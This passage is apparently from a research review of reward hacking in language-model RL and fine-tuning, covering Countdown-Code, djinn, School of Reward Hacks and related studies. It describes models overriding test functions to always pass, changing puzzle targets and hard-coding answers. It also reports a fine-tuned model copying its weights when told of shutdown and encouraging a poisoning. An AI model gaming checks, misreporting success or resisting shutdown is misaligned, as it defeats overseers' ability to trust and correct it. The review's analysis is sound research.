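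Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts in the middle phase taught the model what kind of output would pass. A simpler explanation is that the two kinds of rewrite are separate exploits, which the model may have tried at different rates at first. Rewrites with assertions were common but seldom earned the full reward, so they scored below average and training made them rarer. Rewrites that only print a message nearly always earned it, but they were presumably rare at first and took a few dozen steps to spread. The period after the first exploit declined and before the second spread would look like a return to honesty even if the model had learned nothing from its honest attempts.

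The early rewrites were also probably not attempts to cheat. Wu and Tang reproduce one from step 5, in which Phi-4-mini follows its solution with a test function containing three small checks. Plenty of ordinary code ends this way, and the checks could fail, as one did. Earlier training may have given the models a harmless habit of writing their own tests. Because these tests happened to overwrite the grader, RL could turn the habit into an exploit by reinforcing the versions that tested nothing.

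A shortage of honest reward brought the rewriting back. When Wu and Tang replaced the hard problems with easy ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving problems honestly and never entered the third phase, but the weaker Llama model still did. They also capped the number of correct responses that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10 out of 256 rollouts. Hacking took over sooner in both models when the cap was lower. This experiment is better evidence than the change of problems because it varies the supply of honest reward without changing the tasks. The result also agrees with the earlier calculation, in which hacking took over only where honest solutions were rare.

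*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* also includes a coding environment in which Qwen3-4B hacks by overwriting tests. In the first public version of that environment, the prompt mentioned run_tests but not that a response could redefine it. Before RL, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to in 0.09% of responses, or about one response every four steps at 256 rollouts per step. The model began hacking regularly after 80 to 100 steps of GRPO. By step 200, it passed about 79% of problems only by overriding the tests, and it both solved the problem and overrode the tests in another 14%. The same RL without the loophole left the hacking rate near zero.

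Wu and Tang used the same number of rollouts per step, the same learning rate and the same kind of problem, so the two sets of runs are unusually easy to compare. Phi-4-mini, which rewrote tests often from the start, took about 25 steps to begin hacking successfully, and Qwen3-4B took three or four times as long. But Wu and Tang's own Qwen3-4B run ended with a hacking rate of 79.0%, about the same as the Llama model, which, like Phi-4-mini, had rewritten tests from the first step. The starting rate seems to have affected when models began hacking successfully more than it affected their final rate, although with so few models and slightly different prompts, this is only suggestive.

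### Hacking that barely emerges

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI laboratory, expected to get hacking from RL easily but largely failed. *Investigating reward hacking* describes their testbed, djinn, which has about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own flawed grader, and a secure grader checks whether the solution works. The easiest exploits require only a particular string in a comment. In one of the hardest, the grader computes the expected outputs from the same inputs that it passes to the submitted code, so the code can change those inputs to ones with known answers. The problem descriptions contain clues to the exploit, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages.

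The researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions. They tried both single responses and several turns with feedback, and varied the mixture of exploits and the training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one example run, the gap between the flawed and secure graders' scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even this slow growth overstates the hacking, because many of the "hacks" were buggy but honest solutions that passed a weak set of tests.

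EleutherAI then fine-tuned four models on 371 examples covering 13 of the exploit types and tested them on the other 13. These models were no longer unseeded, but the results separate the ability to hack from the tendency to hack unasked, which an RL run mixes together. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of the new exploits. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Testing only with prompts that asked for hacks would have missed this difference, while testing only without them would probably have led an auditor to conclude that Qwen couldn't hack.

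Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request, though they found a few exploits only after fine-tuning. EleutherAI speculates that Qwen's low propensity to hack also explains why it learned slowly under RL, and switched to GPT-OSS for later work. This is plausible, but the fine-tuning and RL experiments used Qwen models of different sizes, and the fine-tuning results alone don't show that GPT-OSS would hack sooner under RL.

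Zhang studied the kind of buggy solutions that complicated EleutherAI's measurements. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them. An extended version has about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters against the original tests and used the extended ones to find wrong programs that had earned a reward. Before training, about 15% of the Qwen model's programs that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. This share stayed between 14% and 16% over 400 steps of GRPO with no KL penalty. It was also flat in the Llama model and fell slightly in the DeepSeek one, and it did not grow in 800-step runs with these two models. Zhang had set the criteria for growth before the longer runs.

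These programs earn a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, but most look like ordinary mistakes. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 such programs from the Qwen runs and confirmed real bugs in 48%. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faults in the extended tests or disagreements about conventions. A search for signs of deliberate hacking found none. Zhang also examined 11 cases in which the same wrong output kept recurring. In nine of them, that output was at least as common among the wrong-but-passing programs before RL as after it. This is about the clearest documented case of RL preserving errors it didn't create. But these errors are weak evidence about general exploits, because misreading one problem earns no reward on the next.

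### Why the results disagree

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe two accounts in the literature. In one, a model inherits its hacks from the starting checkpoint and RL doesn't change their share of the rewarded answers. In the other, RL amplifies them. They propose that the outcome depends on how widely an exploit works. Because the model uses the same weights for every problem, which the formula for the best distribution leaves out, a problem whose grader accepts the exploit pushes its probability up everywhere, while one whose grader rejects it pushes the probability down because the exploit then scores below average. In a simplified version of their analysis, the net effect, to a first approximation, is to make a hack more likely relative to the honest answer when the share of problems that accept the exploit, weighted towards those where the model uses it often,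 is larger than the model's overall pass rate.

One experiment used a very small transformer that multiplies single digits. The grader accepted the right answer to each of 64 problems plus one particular wrong answer, and the experiment varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. The average probability that an accepted answer was wrong started at about 13%. When each wrong answer worked on only one problem, this probability fell to 2.5%. When one wrong answer worked on all 64, it ended at 16%, a change within the margin of error. At three times that learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points, with an increase in all ten runs. When each problem had its own parameters, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer made no difference. The learning rate had a large effect, though, and at the two highest settings even wrong answers that worked on only one problem became more common.

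A toy model can't prove anything about coding assistants, but the larger studies line up with it fairly well.

| Exploit | Models | Where it works | Result of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the test function | Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.2-3B | Every problem | Takes over from about step 25 |
| Replacing the test function | Qwen3-4B | Every problem | Takes over after 80–100 steps |
| Listing the eastbound trains | Olmo 3 7B, before its RL | Every problem | Spreads from about step 250 |
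| 26 different exploits | Qwen 3, mainly 8B and 14B | Each on some of the problems | Very slow growth, if any |
| Wrong programs that pass weak tests | Three models of 1–1.5B | Particular programs on particular problems | No growth in 400 or 800 steps |

If the djinn problems were divided evenly among the exploits, each exploit would work on about 4% of the problems. Learning one would bring little reward, and trying it on the other 96% would usually be a waste. A model would have to learn more generally that graders have flaws worth looking for, and the fine-tuning results suggest that Qwen is slow to learn this.

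Reinforcement learning seems to amplify an exploit only if the exploit works on enough problems and the model produces it often enough at the start. In the Countdown-Code environment, an exploit works on every puzzle, but only two of eight unseeded models learned to hack. The small Qwen model that Lyu and colleagues trained against language-model judges could have used tricks that worked on most problems, but it produced them so rarely that they never became common.

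Models hack more often before RL when the exploit is simple. A replacement test function takes two lines, and models write functions with that name anyway. Altering a grader's inputs from inside a solution takes planning, and a model that gets it half right gets no reward. Prompts also explain some of the largest differences in hacking rates. The Qwen 3 models in djinn hacked when the prompt told them to look for hacks. A more informative prompt can also reduce hacking. In the Qwen3-4B environment, the final rate dropped to about 21% in a single run when the prompt spelled out what the test function was supposed to do. Some of the hacking under the shorter prompt may therefore have come from a misunderstanding that RL rewarded.

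Model family can't be the main reason that EleutherAI's results differ from Wu and Tang's, because Qwen3-8B appears in both studies. EleutherAI's results suggest that Qwen 3 models are slow to hack, but Wu and Tang's Qwen3-4B and 8B models both ended up hacking on more than three quarters of the test problems. Family does appear to matter when the task is held constant, as in the comparison of Qwen 3 32B with GPT-OSS 20B. It can also affect hacking by affecting how many problems a model can solve honestly. On the easier LeetCode problems, Phi-4-mini stayed honest and Llama-3.2-3B did not, apparently because Llama solved fewer of them.

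The effect of earlier RL is the hardest to isolate. Earlier RL might teach a model to look for flaws in graders, which would fit R1-Zero's high rate and the appearance of lists in Olmo 3.1. It might also make a model better at solving tasks honestly, which would reduce the advantage of hacking. No pair of runs above differs only in earlier RL, so both possibilities remain open.

### What a short run without hacking can show

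A run in which hacking never takes off shows only that training did not amplify the available exploits for that model, prompt and grader within the steps allowed. Hacking might still take off in a longer run. Helff and colleagues would have seen only infrequent hacking if they had stopped the Olmo run after 200 steps or the Qwen3-4B run after 60, but it took off about 50 steps later in the Olmo run and at most 40 steps later in the Qwen3-4B run.

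The negative results are more informative when researchers calculate how large an effect they could have missed. Zhang tracked how often the only rewarded responses in a group were wrong programs. For the DeepSeek model, the 800-step runs had an 80% chance of detecting growth of 0.43 percentage points per 100 steps, and the measured trend was close to zero. The Llama runs were much less sensitive and would have missed a rise of about four points over the whole run 63% of the time, so Zhang treats only the DeepSeek result as a refutation. EleutherAI gave no comparable figure for its runs, so they could have missed slow growth.

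The measured rate of hacking also depends on whether the experimenter counts attempts or only successes. In Wu and Tang's runs, attempts were already common in the first ten steps, but few succeeded. A low rate can mean that the model doesn't try to hack, that it tries and fails, or that the grader rejects what it tries, and each has a different implication for a longer run. If attempts are common but fail, the model may need only a small change in the exploit to succeed. Asking the model to hack helps to distinguish these cases, as it did with Qwen 3 32B.

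The length of the run matters most in comparisons with seeded models. If a seeded model is hacking by step 100 and an otherwise identical unseeded model is not, the seeding made hacking start earlier. But the unseeded model might have reached the same rate by step 300, in which case the seeding changed only the timing.

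## Experiments with a small share of hacks in the fine-tuning data

In Countdown-Code, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same student model on data with and without hacks, which the teacher model had produced without being prompted to cheat. Hacks made up only about 1.2% of the data, but one student trained with the hacks reached a hacking rate of 96% after RL, while its copy trained without them stayed near zero. The same hacks had little effect on other student models, so the effect depends a great deal on the model.

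### The environment

Each puzzle asks for an arithmetic expression that uses every given number exactly once and equals a target. The puzzle comes as two Python files. The first, solution.py, has the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the expression. The second, test.py, has a function that checks whether the expression uses the right numbers, includes only digits, operators and brackets, and equals the target. Under the rules in the prompt, the model must return both files and earns a reward only for a passing test in the required format.

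The training program runs the returned test.py on the returned solution.py and gives a proxy reward of 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 only if the expression solves the original puzzle, whatever the model has done to the files. RL used the proxy reward and a basic reward for correct formatting, and the true reward was used only for evaluation.

The loophole exists because the program runs the model's own copy of the test. An honest response has to reproduce the checking function in full, and could lose the reward through a copying error. A response that replaces the function with one that always returns True is shorter and passes whatever the expression is. Hacking is therefore easier than answering honestly, even for a model that can do the arithmetic.

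In one puzzle, the goal is to make 57 from the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10. One solution is 83 − 96/6 − 10. Khalifa and colleagues reproduce two responses that missed it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after contaminated SFT and RL, wrote that 96 − 83 is 13 and that it would keep experimenting, then wrote that an exhaustive search had failed. It replaced the checking function with one that always returns True and left the expression empty. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, after RL without the SFT, tried three expressions that came to 29, 163 and 175. It wrote that the puzzle might contain an error, chose 175 as the closest to 57 although it was the furthest of the three, and changed the target to 175.

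Both responses are hacks because they have a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, but the 7-billion-parameter model's response is better evidence of cheating. That model described its override as a way to guarantee that the test would pass. The smaller model's reasoning reads more like a muddled attempt to correct a faulty question, and RL then happened to reward that attempt.

### How the filter kept the hacks

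Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, each with a summary of its reasoning. o4-mini solved nearly all the puzzles, but when it couldn't solve one, it sometimes rewrote the checking logic or made it return True. The researchers then filtered by outcome, keeping the 15,599 solutions that earned the proxy reward, roughly 187 of which were hacks.

The filter discarded only about 400 solutions, so it hardly changed the share of hacks. If the round figure of 16,000 is exact, o4-mini failed to produce a correct solution about 590 times, and about a third of those attempts were hacks. The rest were wrong answers that didn't pass the test, and the filter removed them all. The students therefore never see the teacher fail to solve a puzzle without hacking. They are much weaker than o4-mini and get stuck much more often, so the 1.2% share of hacks may understate how often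 these examples are relevant to them.

The reasoning summaries may have made this worse. A summary leaves out most of the teacher's working, so a student can learn to write that a search failed without learning to search. On the 57 puzzle, the 7-billion-parameter model tried one subtraction and then claimed to have searched exhaustively, which fits this explanation. Nobody asked o4-mini to cheat or deliberately selected its hacks, so the contamination is more realistic than in experiments where researchers write the hacks themselves. A developer who distils from a strong model and filters by unit tests could easily end up with similar data.

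### RL with and without the hacks

The study covers eight models of 3 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen and Llama families. RL training for each model consisted of five passes over 4,000 puzzles that were not in the SFT data, with a batch size of 32 and eight rollouts per puzzle. If the batch size counts puzzles, each model trained for 625 steps with 256 rollouts per step.

In the first set of runs, Khalifa and colleagues applied RL directly to the released models. Two of the eight, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles despite the loophole. In the second set, the researchers trained these six with SFT on the contaminated data for five epochs before applying RL.

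| Model | Weights trained | RL alone | Contaminated SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | LoRA | No hacking | 80–90% at its peak in training, 96% in the final evaluation |
| Qwen3-8B | LoRA | No hacking | Slower start, but also 80–90% at its peak |
| Qwen3-4B | All | No hacking | Slow start, then uses the loophole |
| Llama-3.2-3B | All | No hacking | Under 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | All | No hacking | Under 20% |
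| Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | No hacking | Near zero throughout |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | All | Learns to hack | Not in this comparison |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | LoRA | Learns to hack | Not in this comparison |

All six models began RL with a hacking rate near zero, and those that learned to hack did so within about 100 steps. The Qwen3-4B model that learned to overwrite LeetCode tests without contaminated SFT took about as long, starting from a hacking rate of 0.09%. The contaminated SFT may therefore have only raised the hacking rate to roughly one in 1,000 responses. This comparison is rough because the tasks differ, and the published curves are too smooth to distinguish 0.1% from zero.

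These runs differ from RL alone in two ways, because the SFT data includes hacks and also teaches the models to solve the puzzles and return the files properly. To separate the two effects, Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the data and repeated the SFT and the same RL. Hacking then stayed near zero for the whole run, and the true reward settled at about 0.78, higher than in any of their trials of preventive measures during RL. They ran this control only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the most susceptible model. The evidence for that model is strong, because neither RL alone nor honest SFT followed by RL led to hacking, but adding fewer than 200 hacks to the same SFT data did. For the other models, part of the change could come from SFT in general.

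Hacking also replaced honest solutions. The true reward fell as hacking rose rapidly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and it stopped rising in the two models that learned to hack from RL alone. This seems to conflict with the formula for the best distribution, under which RL keeps the ratio of hacks to honest solutions fixed if they earn the same reward. But the formula assumes that training can always turn failed honest attempts into successful ones. A real model can't do that for a puzzle it doesn't know how to solve, although it can always override the check.

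Suppose honest attempts succeed 60% of the time and overrides are rare but always succeed. In GRPO, each success then gets an advantage of about 0.8. The average advantage of honest attempts is zero, because the failures cancel out the successes, while that of overrides is 0.8. The update therefore favours overriding the check over trying to solve the puzzle, as long as honest attempts sometimes fail. In the clean copy, they still failed about 22% of the time at the end of its run.

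### The students used the teacher's exploit

The models overwrote the test almost every time, as o4-mini had, which is further evidence that the demonstrations caused the hack. If SFT had only sped up learning or made the models more willing to cheat in general, we would expect at least some of them to loosen the puzzle, as models that learned to hack from RL alone did.

The difference also affects how to fix the problem, because making test.py read-only would stop the teacher's exploit, but the model could still change the target in solution.py. A developer who inspected a seeded model and fixed the first exploit might well see the second in a later run.

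### Raising the share of hacks

Khalifa and colleagues then tested whether the small models had resisted only because they had seen too few hacks. They built three fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples, with 5%, 10% and 20% hacks. Hacking reliably emerged during RL even at 5%, so the small models' resistance depended on how many hacks they had seen.

These sets contain 100, 200 and 400 hacks. The original pool had only about 187, so the two larger sets must include repeated examples or hacks from another source. If they repeat examples, a model given the 20% set was trained on each hack at least twice as often per pass but on no greater variety of hacks, so any difference between the two higher ratios is harder to interpret.

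The three sets are the same size, so the ratio of hacks rises with their number, and comparing the sets can't show which one matters. The small models mostly didn't learn to hack from the original data, which had 187 hacks among 15,599 examples, but they did from 100 hacks among 2,000. The effect grew even though the number of hacks fell by almost half, so the number alone can't explain the result.

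But the original data also included about eight times as many honest solutions. These diluted the hacks and gave the models much more practice at the puzzles, which would make overriding the test less of an advantage in RL. The ratio could therefore affect both how often the model hacks when RL begins and how well it does without hacking.

Khalifa and colleagues attribute the small models' resistance partly to their size, but they also trained those models differently. They trained every weight of the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models. For the larger ones they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They used the same learning rates for both groups, although LoRA and full fine-tuning usually need different ones. The small models may have behaved differently because of their size, the training method or both. Size can't be the whole explanation,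 since Llama-3.1-8B resisted more firmly than the 3-billion-parameter models.

### Ratio or number: the comparison with data poisoning

Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into training data, seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

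The same pattern appeared when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed. The amount of clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but it hardly affected the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo gave a similar result.

Khalifa and colleagues suggest that their results differ because their models are much smaller and need a higher concentration of hacks. This explanation is weak, because Souly and colleagues poisoned a model with 600 million parameters, which is smaller than any in Countdown-Code. They also used fine-tuning to plant a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, the model that never started hacking in Countdown-Code.

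The trigger is a more likely explanation. Fine-tuning pushes a model towards the frequencies in its data, separately for each kind of prompt it can tell apart. If h examples show the bad behaviour and c examples show good behaviour on the same kind of prompt, a perfect imitator behaves badly with probability

h / (h + c)

In a backdoor attack, every example that contains the trigger is poisoned, so c is zero for those prompts and the fraction is 1, regardless of how much clean data there is elsewhere. The attacker only needs enough examples for the model to learn the association, and that number could well be nearly constant. Countdown-Code has no trigger, and its honest solutions answer the same kind of prompt as the hacks. Each honest solution therefore lowers the fraction, which is 187/15,599, or 1.2%, in the original data.

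The contrast may be less sharp, because getting stuck could work as a kind of trigger. Every example in which the teacher failed to find a solution ends in a hack. Adding honest solutions wouldn't weaken that association, but it would make the student better at the puzzles and so less likely to get stuck. An experimenter could check this by starting a fine-tuned model's response with a statement that the search has failed and counting how often the model then overrides the test.

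The two studies also measure success at different points. Souly and colleagues tested for the backdoor without any RL, and in one experiment it faded slowly under further clean training. By that standard, the contaminated SFT in Countdown-Code would count as a failed attack, since the models hardly hacked when it ended. But the RL that followed rewarded the hack, so even a tendency too weak to show up in an ordinary test was enough for RL to strengthen. Rewarding the hack during RL could reduce the number of examples needed. Lyu and colleagues planted tricks for fooling a language-model judge with only 36 to 40 examples in 2,000.

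An experiment that varied the number of hacks and their share of the data separately would settle most of this. It might put either 100 or 400 hacks into sets of either 2,000 or 16,000 examples, measure the hacking rate after SFT, and then run the same RL on each model. If the trigger explanation is right, the rate after SFT should depend on the hacks' share of the data if they have no trigger, and on their number if they do. Souly and colleagues tried only a few backdoors and leave open whether other behaviours need more data.

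### Hacking on ordinary coding problems

Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether models that had learned to hack puzzles would hack on HumanEval and LeetCode problems. They showed each model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. Another model, GPT-5 nano, judged whether each solution exploited the visible tests, for example by copying their expected outputs. The hacking rate is the number of confirmed exploits divided by the number of solutions that passed all the visible tests.

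| Model | HumanEval, before SFT | HumanEval, after SFT and RL | LeetCode, after SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 17% | 10% |

Qwen3-8B hacked in only 3% of its HumanEval solutions after SFT, so most of its increase in hacking came during RL on the puzzles. Some of the hacks were blatant. One problem asks for the largest number that divides n and is smaller than n, and both visible tests, for 3 and 7, expect the answer 1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote a function that always returns 1, with a comment about overriding the implementation to make the test pass. On another problem, Qwen3-8B wrote code that checked whether the input was one of the two visible lists and returned the stored answer.

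The models had overwritten the test on the puzzles, but on HumanEval they hard-coded answers. Khalifa and colleagues take this to mean that the models had acquired a general disposition to exploit the proxy reward, rather than learning one technique. This reading is reasonable, and the comment about overriding the implementation supports it. But the judge's instructions described hard-coding, so the judge was most likely to find hard-coding.

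The rate can also rise without any increase in hacking. If RL on arithmetic puzzles made a model worse at ordinary programming, fewer honest solutions would pass the visible tests, and the same number of hacks would make up a larger share of the passing solutions. The HumanEval results compare each model only with its own earlier stages. Testing the copy that went through clean SFT and the same RL would show how much of the increase comes from the hacks in the fine-tuning data.

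The judge's reliability is also uncertain, because the published agreement figures for HumanEval can't all be right if the labels are yes or no. With 75% raw agreement, Cohen's kappa cannot exceed about 0.53, but the figures for Qwen3-8B after SFT are 75% and 0.70. Six of the eight pairs of HumanEval figures are impossible for this reason. The LeetCode figures are consistent, with raw agreement between 88% and 97%, but the models hacked less on that benchmark.

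The ranking of the models also changed between versions of the paper. An earlier version gave Qwen3-8B a hacking rate of 41% on HumanEval and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B 17%, and the later version reverses their order. The later version attributes Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's high rate to its specialised training on code, but that rate is only three percentage points above that of the general-purpose model of the same size. The earlier version also included Llama-3.1-8B, which the later version omits. That model had no confirmed hacks on HumanEval before SFT but hacked there afterwards, even though it never hacked on the puzzles. If that result is sound, contaminated data can give a model a disposition to hack that doesn't appear in the environment the data came from, and a developer who checked only that environment would miss it.

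### Other groups' results

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), from a group at MIT, is the closest to a replication. It used Countdown-Code to test a new training method, with demonstrations of which 10% were hacks. The model hacked little after SFT, but RL on the proxy reward then made it hack almost all the time. This confirms that a low rate of hacking after SFT on contaminated data doesn't rule out heavy hacking after RL. The new method, which also rewards the model for resembling the demonstrations, raised the true success rate from 20% to 60% with little hacking. The experiment doesn't test the 1% figure, since the share of hacks was about eight times as high as in the original data, and it has no arm with clean demonstrations.

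A similar pattern appears outside code. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes RL on science questions, such as deriving a partition function. A language model graded the answers against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should cover. Before RL, one version of the student model learned by SFT from teacher responses written to satisfy the rubric. The other learned by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses and the teacher's probabilities guide the updates.

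By step 600 of RL, 75.2% of the first version's responses contained phrases that referred to the rubric or praised the answer's own correctness or structure, compared with 1.7% of the second's. When the same judge regraded the flagged responses with instructions to ignore such claims, the first version's overall score dropped from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's barely changed. Much of the first version's reward had come from claiming to meet the rubric. The habit could plausibly have come from the teacher's responses, which were meant to satisfy the grader. But the two versions differ in their whole training method, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the teacher's wording the way the clean-SFT control does in Countdown-Code.

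### How far the 1% result reaches

In the Countdown-Code experiments, about 1% contamination was enough for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to internalise reward hacking, and Qwen3-4B did so more slowly. Llama-3.1-8B did not, and the remaining two models stayed below 20%. The claim in the paper's abstract, that as little as 1% is enough for models to internalise reward hacking, therefore applies to only three of the six models. The 1% figure is roughly the share of hacks that o4-mini happened to produce, not a threshold. Khalifa and colleagues did not test a lower share, so fewer hacks might have been enough for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

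They also report no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, show how much this can matter. They did 325 RL runs on LeetCode problems with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, repeating each training set-up with different seeds. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the rollouts were hacks. When they used five runs to estimate the median onset in five other runs of the same set-up, the estimate was off by 23.5% on average. Estimates from single runs would normally be worse.

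Random variation of this size can't plausibly explain the main result, in which one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started hacking within about 100 steps and the clean copy had not started by the end of the run. The smaller differences are much less certain. Another seed could change the slower start of the Qwen3 models, the modest hacking rates of the 3-billion-parameter models, and which two models hacked without SFT. Repeating the runs would take fairly little compute, since each experiment took at most 60 hours on two older graphics processors.

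Countdown-Code is also a single toy task, and its grader is unusually exposed because the model can read the test, must return it, and can disable it with one line. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that the hacks are overt and take a single turn, and that some real systems hide the tests or prevent the model from editing them. The student would have more to learn if the exploit were more complicated, so 187 examples might not be enough.

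## Fine-tuning on data made of hacks, and on data with the hacks removed

Only about one in 80 examples in the original Countdown-Code data was a hack. Researchers have also fine-tuned models on data that consists almost entirely of hacks, to see how far the hacking spreads. Others have removed every visible hack from the data and found that fine-tuning on the rest can still make a model hack more.

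### A thousand harmless hacks

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *School of Reward Hacks*, assembled 1,073 short dialogues covering 35 tasks. In each dialogue, the user asks for something modest, such as a poem, an email or a simple function, and explains how they will score the answer, for example by counting polite phrases, running a few unit tests or checking that the sentences are short. The assistant then gives a poor answer that scores well. GPT-4o wrote the dialogues, and a GPT-4o judge removed any with harmful or dishonest content.

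Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B on these dialogues, and trained control models on examples without hacks. They averaged results across ten fine-tuning runs with the hacks and six with the control data. The models trained on hacks scored above both baselines on five of seven tests of reward seeking. Some of these tests resembled the training data, for instance by rewarding a repeated key phrase. Others let the model influence how it was evaluated. The models trained on hacks tended to choose a grader likely to overlook a bad answer, and when asked to write their own reward function, they often wrote one that always returned the maximum.

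A harder test placed the model in a chess game that it could win by tampering with the software. The fine-tuned model tried to hack 94% of the time, even without a prompt to do so. But when the prompt asked for a hack, fine-tuning lowered the success rate from 27% to 8%. The control model had a similar problem, so Taylor and colleagues attribute it to the single-turn format of the dialogues. Since fine-tuning made the model more likely to attempt hacks but worse at them, an RL run that started from such a model would contain many attempts, most of which the grader would reject.

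GPT-4.1 also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to scores. It described setting up a dictatorship, encouraged a user to poison her husband and, when told it would be shut down, sometimes tried to copy its weights. It generally misbehaved in these ways less often than models trained on insecure code or harmful medical advice. Fine-tuning on the coding tasks alone did not produce this wider misbehavior, which appeared only when the data included a broader mix of hacks, with examples such as badly over-optimised poems. Experiments that use only code, like most of those on hacking priors, may therefore underestimate how much misbehavior a varied set of hacks would cause.

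An earlier paper, *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* (2024), tested whether hacking spreads to new tasks. It trained GPT-3.5 Turbo by expert iteration, in which a model produces several responses and is then trained on the highest-scoring ones. After training on datasets with exploitable rewards, the model hacked 2.6 times as often as before on datasets it had not seen.

*Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* tests whether training a model on minor hacks leads it to commit serious ones. Each task describes how a program will compute the reward and makes clear that the hack is forbidden. In one, a drone surveys a warehouse after a fire and earns a point for each hot spot it films. It can earn more by starting new fires with a welding torch and deleting the torch from its log. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 tasks whose hacks did only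 minor harm. The example responses earned the highest possible reward, using the hack if it worked and earning the reward honestly otherwise.

The rate of successful hacking on tasks that required serious harm and the evasion of oversight then rose from 28% to 78%. When the training tasks had no oversight to evade, it still rose from 23% to 50%. The starting rates of 28% and 23% come from the same original model on the same kind of test, so differences of about five points could be chance, but both increases are much larger. GPT-4.1-mini showed no significant change in the second experiment. Human reviewers judged 22 of 25 hackable tasks to be sound, so the tasks are accurate enough to measure effects of this size. But all the tasks came from one generation process, so the difference between the minor-harm and serious-harm tasks may be smaller than it looks.

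### What data full of hacks can show about a trace

These studies are good evidence that a model can learn something more general than the exploits it sees, but much weaker evidence about how many hacks that takes. Khalifa and colleagues contrast the data in *School of Reward Hacks*, which is mostly hacks, with their own, which contains very few.

The earlier fraction h / (h + c), the share of bad examples among those with the same kind of prompt, helps explain why the percentages are not comparable. In *School of Reward Hacks*, every prompt that states a scoring rule is followed by a hack, so the fraction is 1 for those prompts. In data distilled from a strong model, most prompts with unit tests are followed by an honest solution, and the fraction is close to zero.

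Taylor and colleagues found that both the hacking and the wider misbehavior persisted when they heavily diluted the hacks with other dialogues. This appears to make their result more relevant to data with only a trace of hacks, but that depends on what the other dialogues contain. If the added prompts state no scoring rule, every example that does state one is still a hack, and the model can learn to hack on just those prompts.

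The low-harm study contains an accidental example of this kind of dilution. To avoid false alarms from OpenAI's safety filter, the researchers mixed their roughly 750 tasks with around 10,000 two-digit additions. The tasks made up only about 7% of the training examples, and the hacks at most that, yet hacking rose steeply. A sum such as 44 + 63 probably teaches the model little about how to behave on a drone mission, because the two are so different. The researchers assumed that the sums made little difference but did not test this.

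None of the supervised fine-tuning experiments here went on to RL, so they measure only a model's propensity to hack and can't show whether a model that still behaves well has acquired a hacking prior. Results also vary by model. EleutherAI found that the effects of fine-tuning on exploits carried over to other coding problems much more readily in GPT-OSS than in Qwen 3.

### Honest answers written under a hacking prompt

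In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) constructed a case in which removing hacks from the training data does not prevent hacking. Each of their coding problems comes with test cases, one of which is wrong. For example, a test for a function that returns the smallest of three numbers might expect 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A solution can pass every test only by including a special case for the wrong one, which counts as a hack.

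The procedure has five steps.

1. GPT-4o-mini writes ten responses to each problem, with reasoning followed by code. The system prompt tells it to pass the tests even if that means special-casing the incorrect ones, and warns that it won't get a reward otherwise.
2. A language model labels each response as a hack if the code is special-cased to at least one test. Under this prompt, 28% of responses are hacks.
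3. The researchers keep one honest response per problem, drop any problem that has none, and check the result by hand.
4. They delete the system prompt and fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the neutral requests and honest responses.
5. They test the model on new problems of the same kind, with and without the system prompt.

The fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original, although every response in its training data ended in honest code. In the control, the researchers fine-tuned on the same responses but kept the system prompt, and the hacking rate fell. The two runs differed only in whether the training examples included the prompt, so the honest code alone can't have caused the increase.

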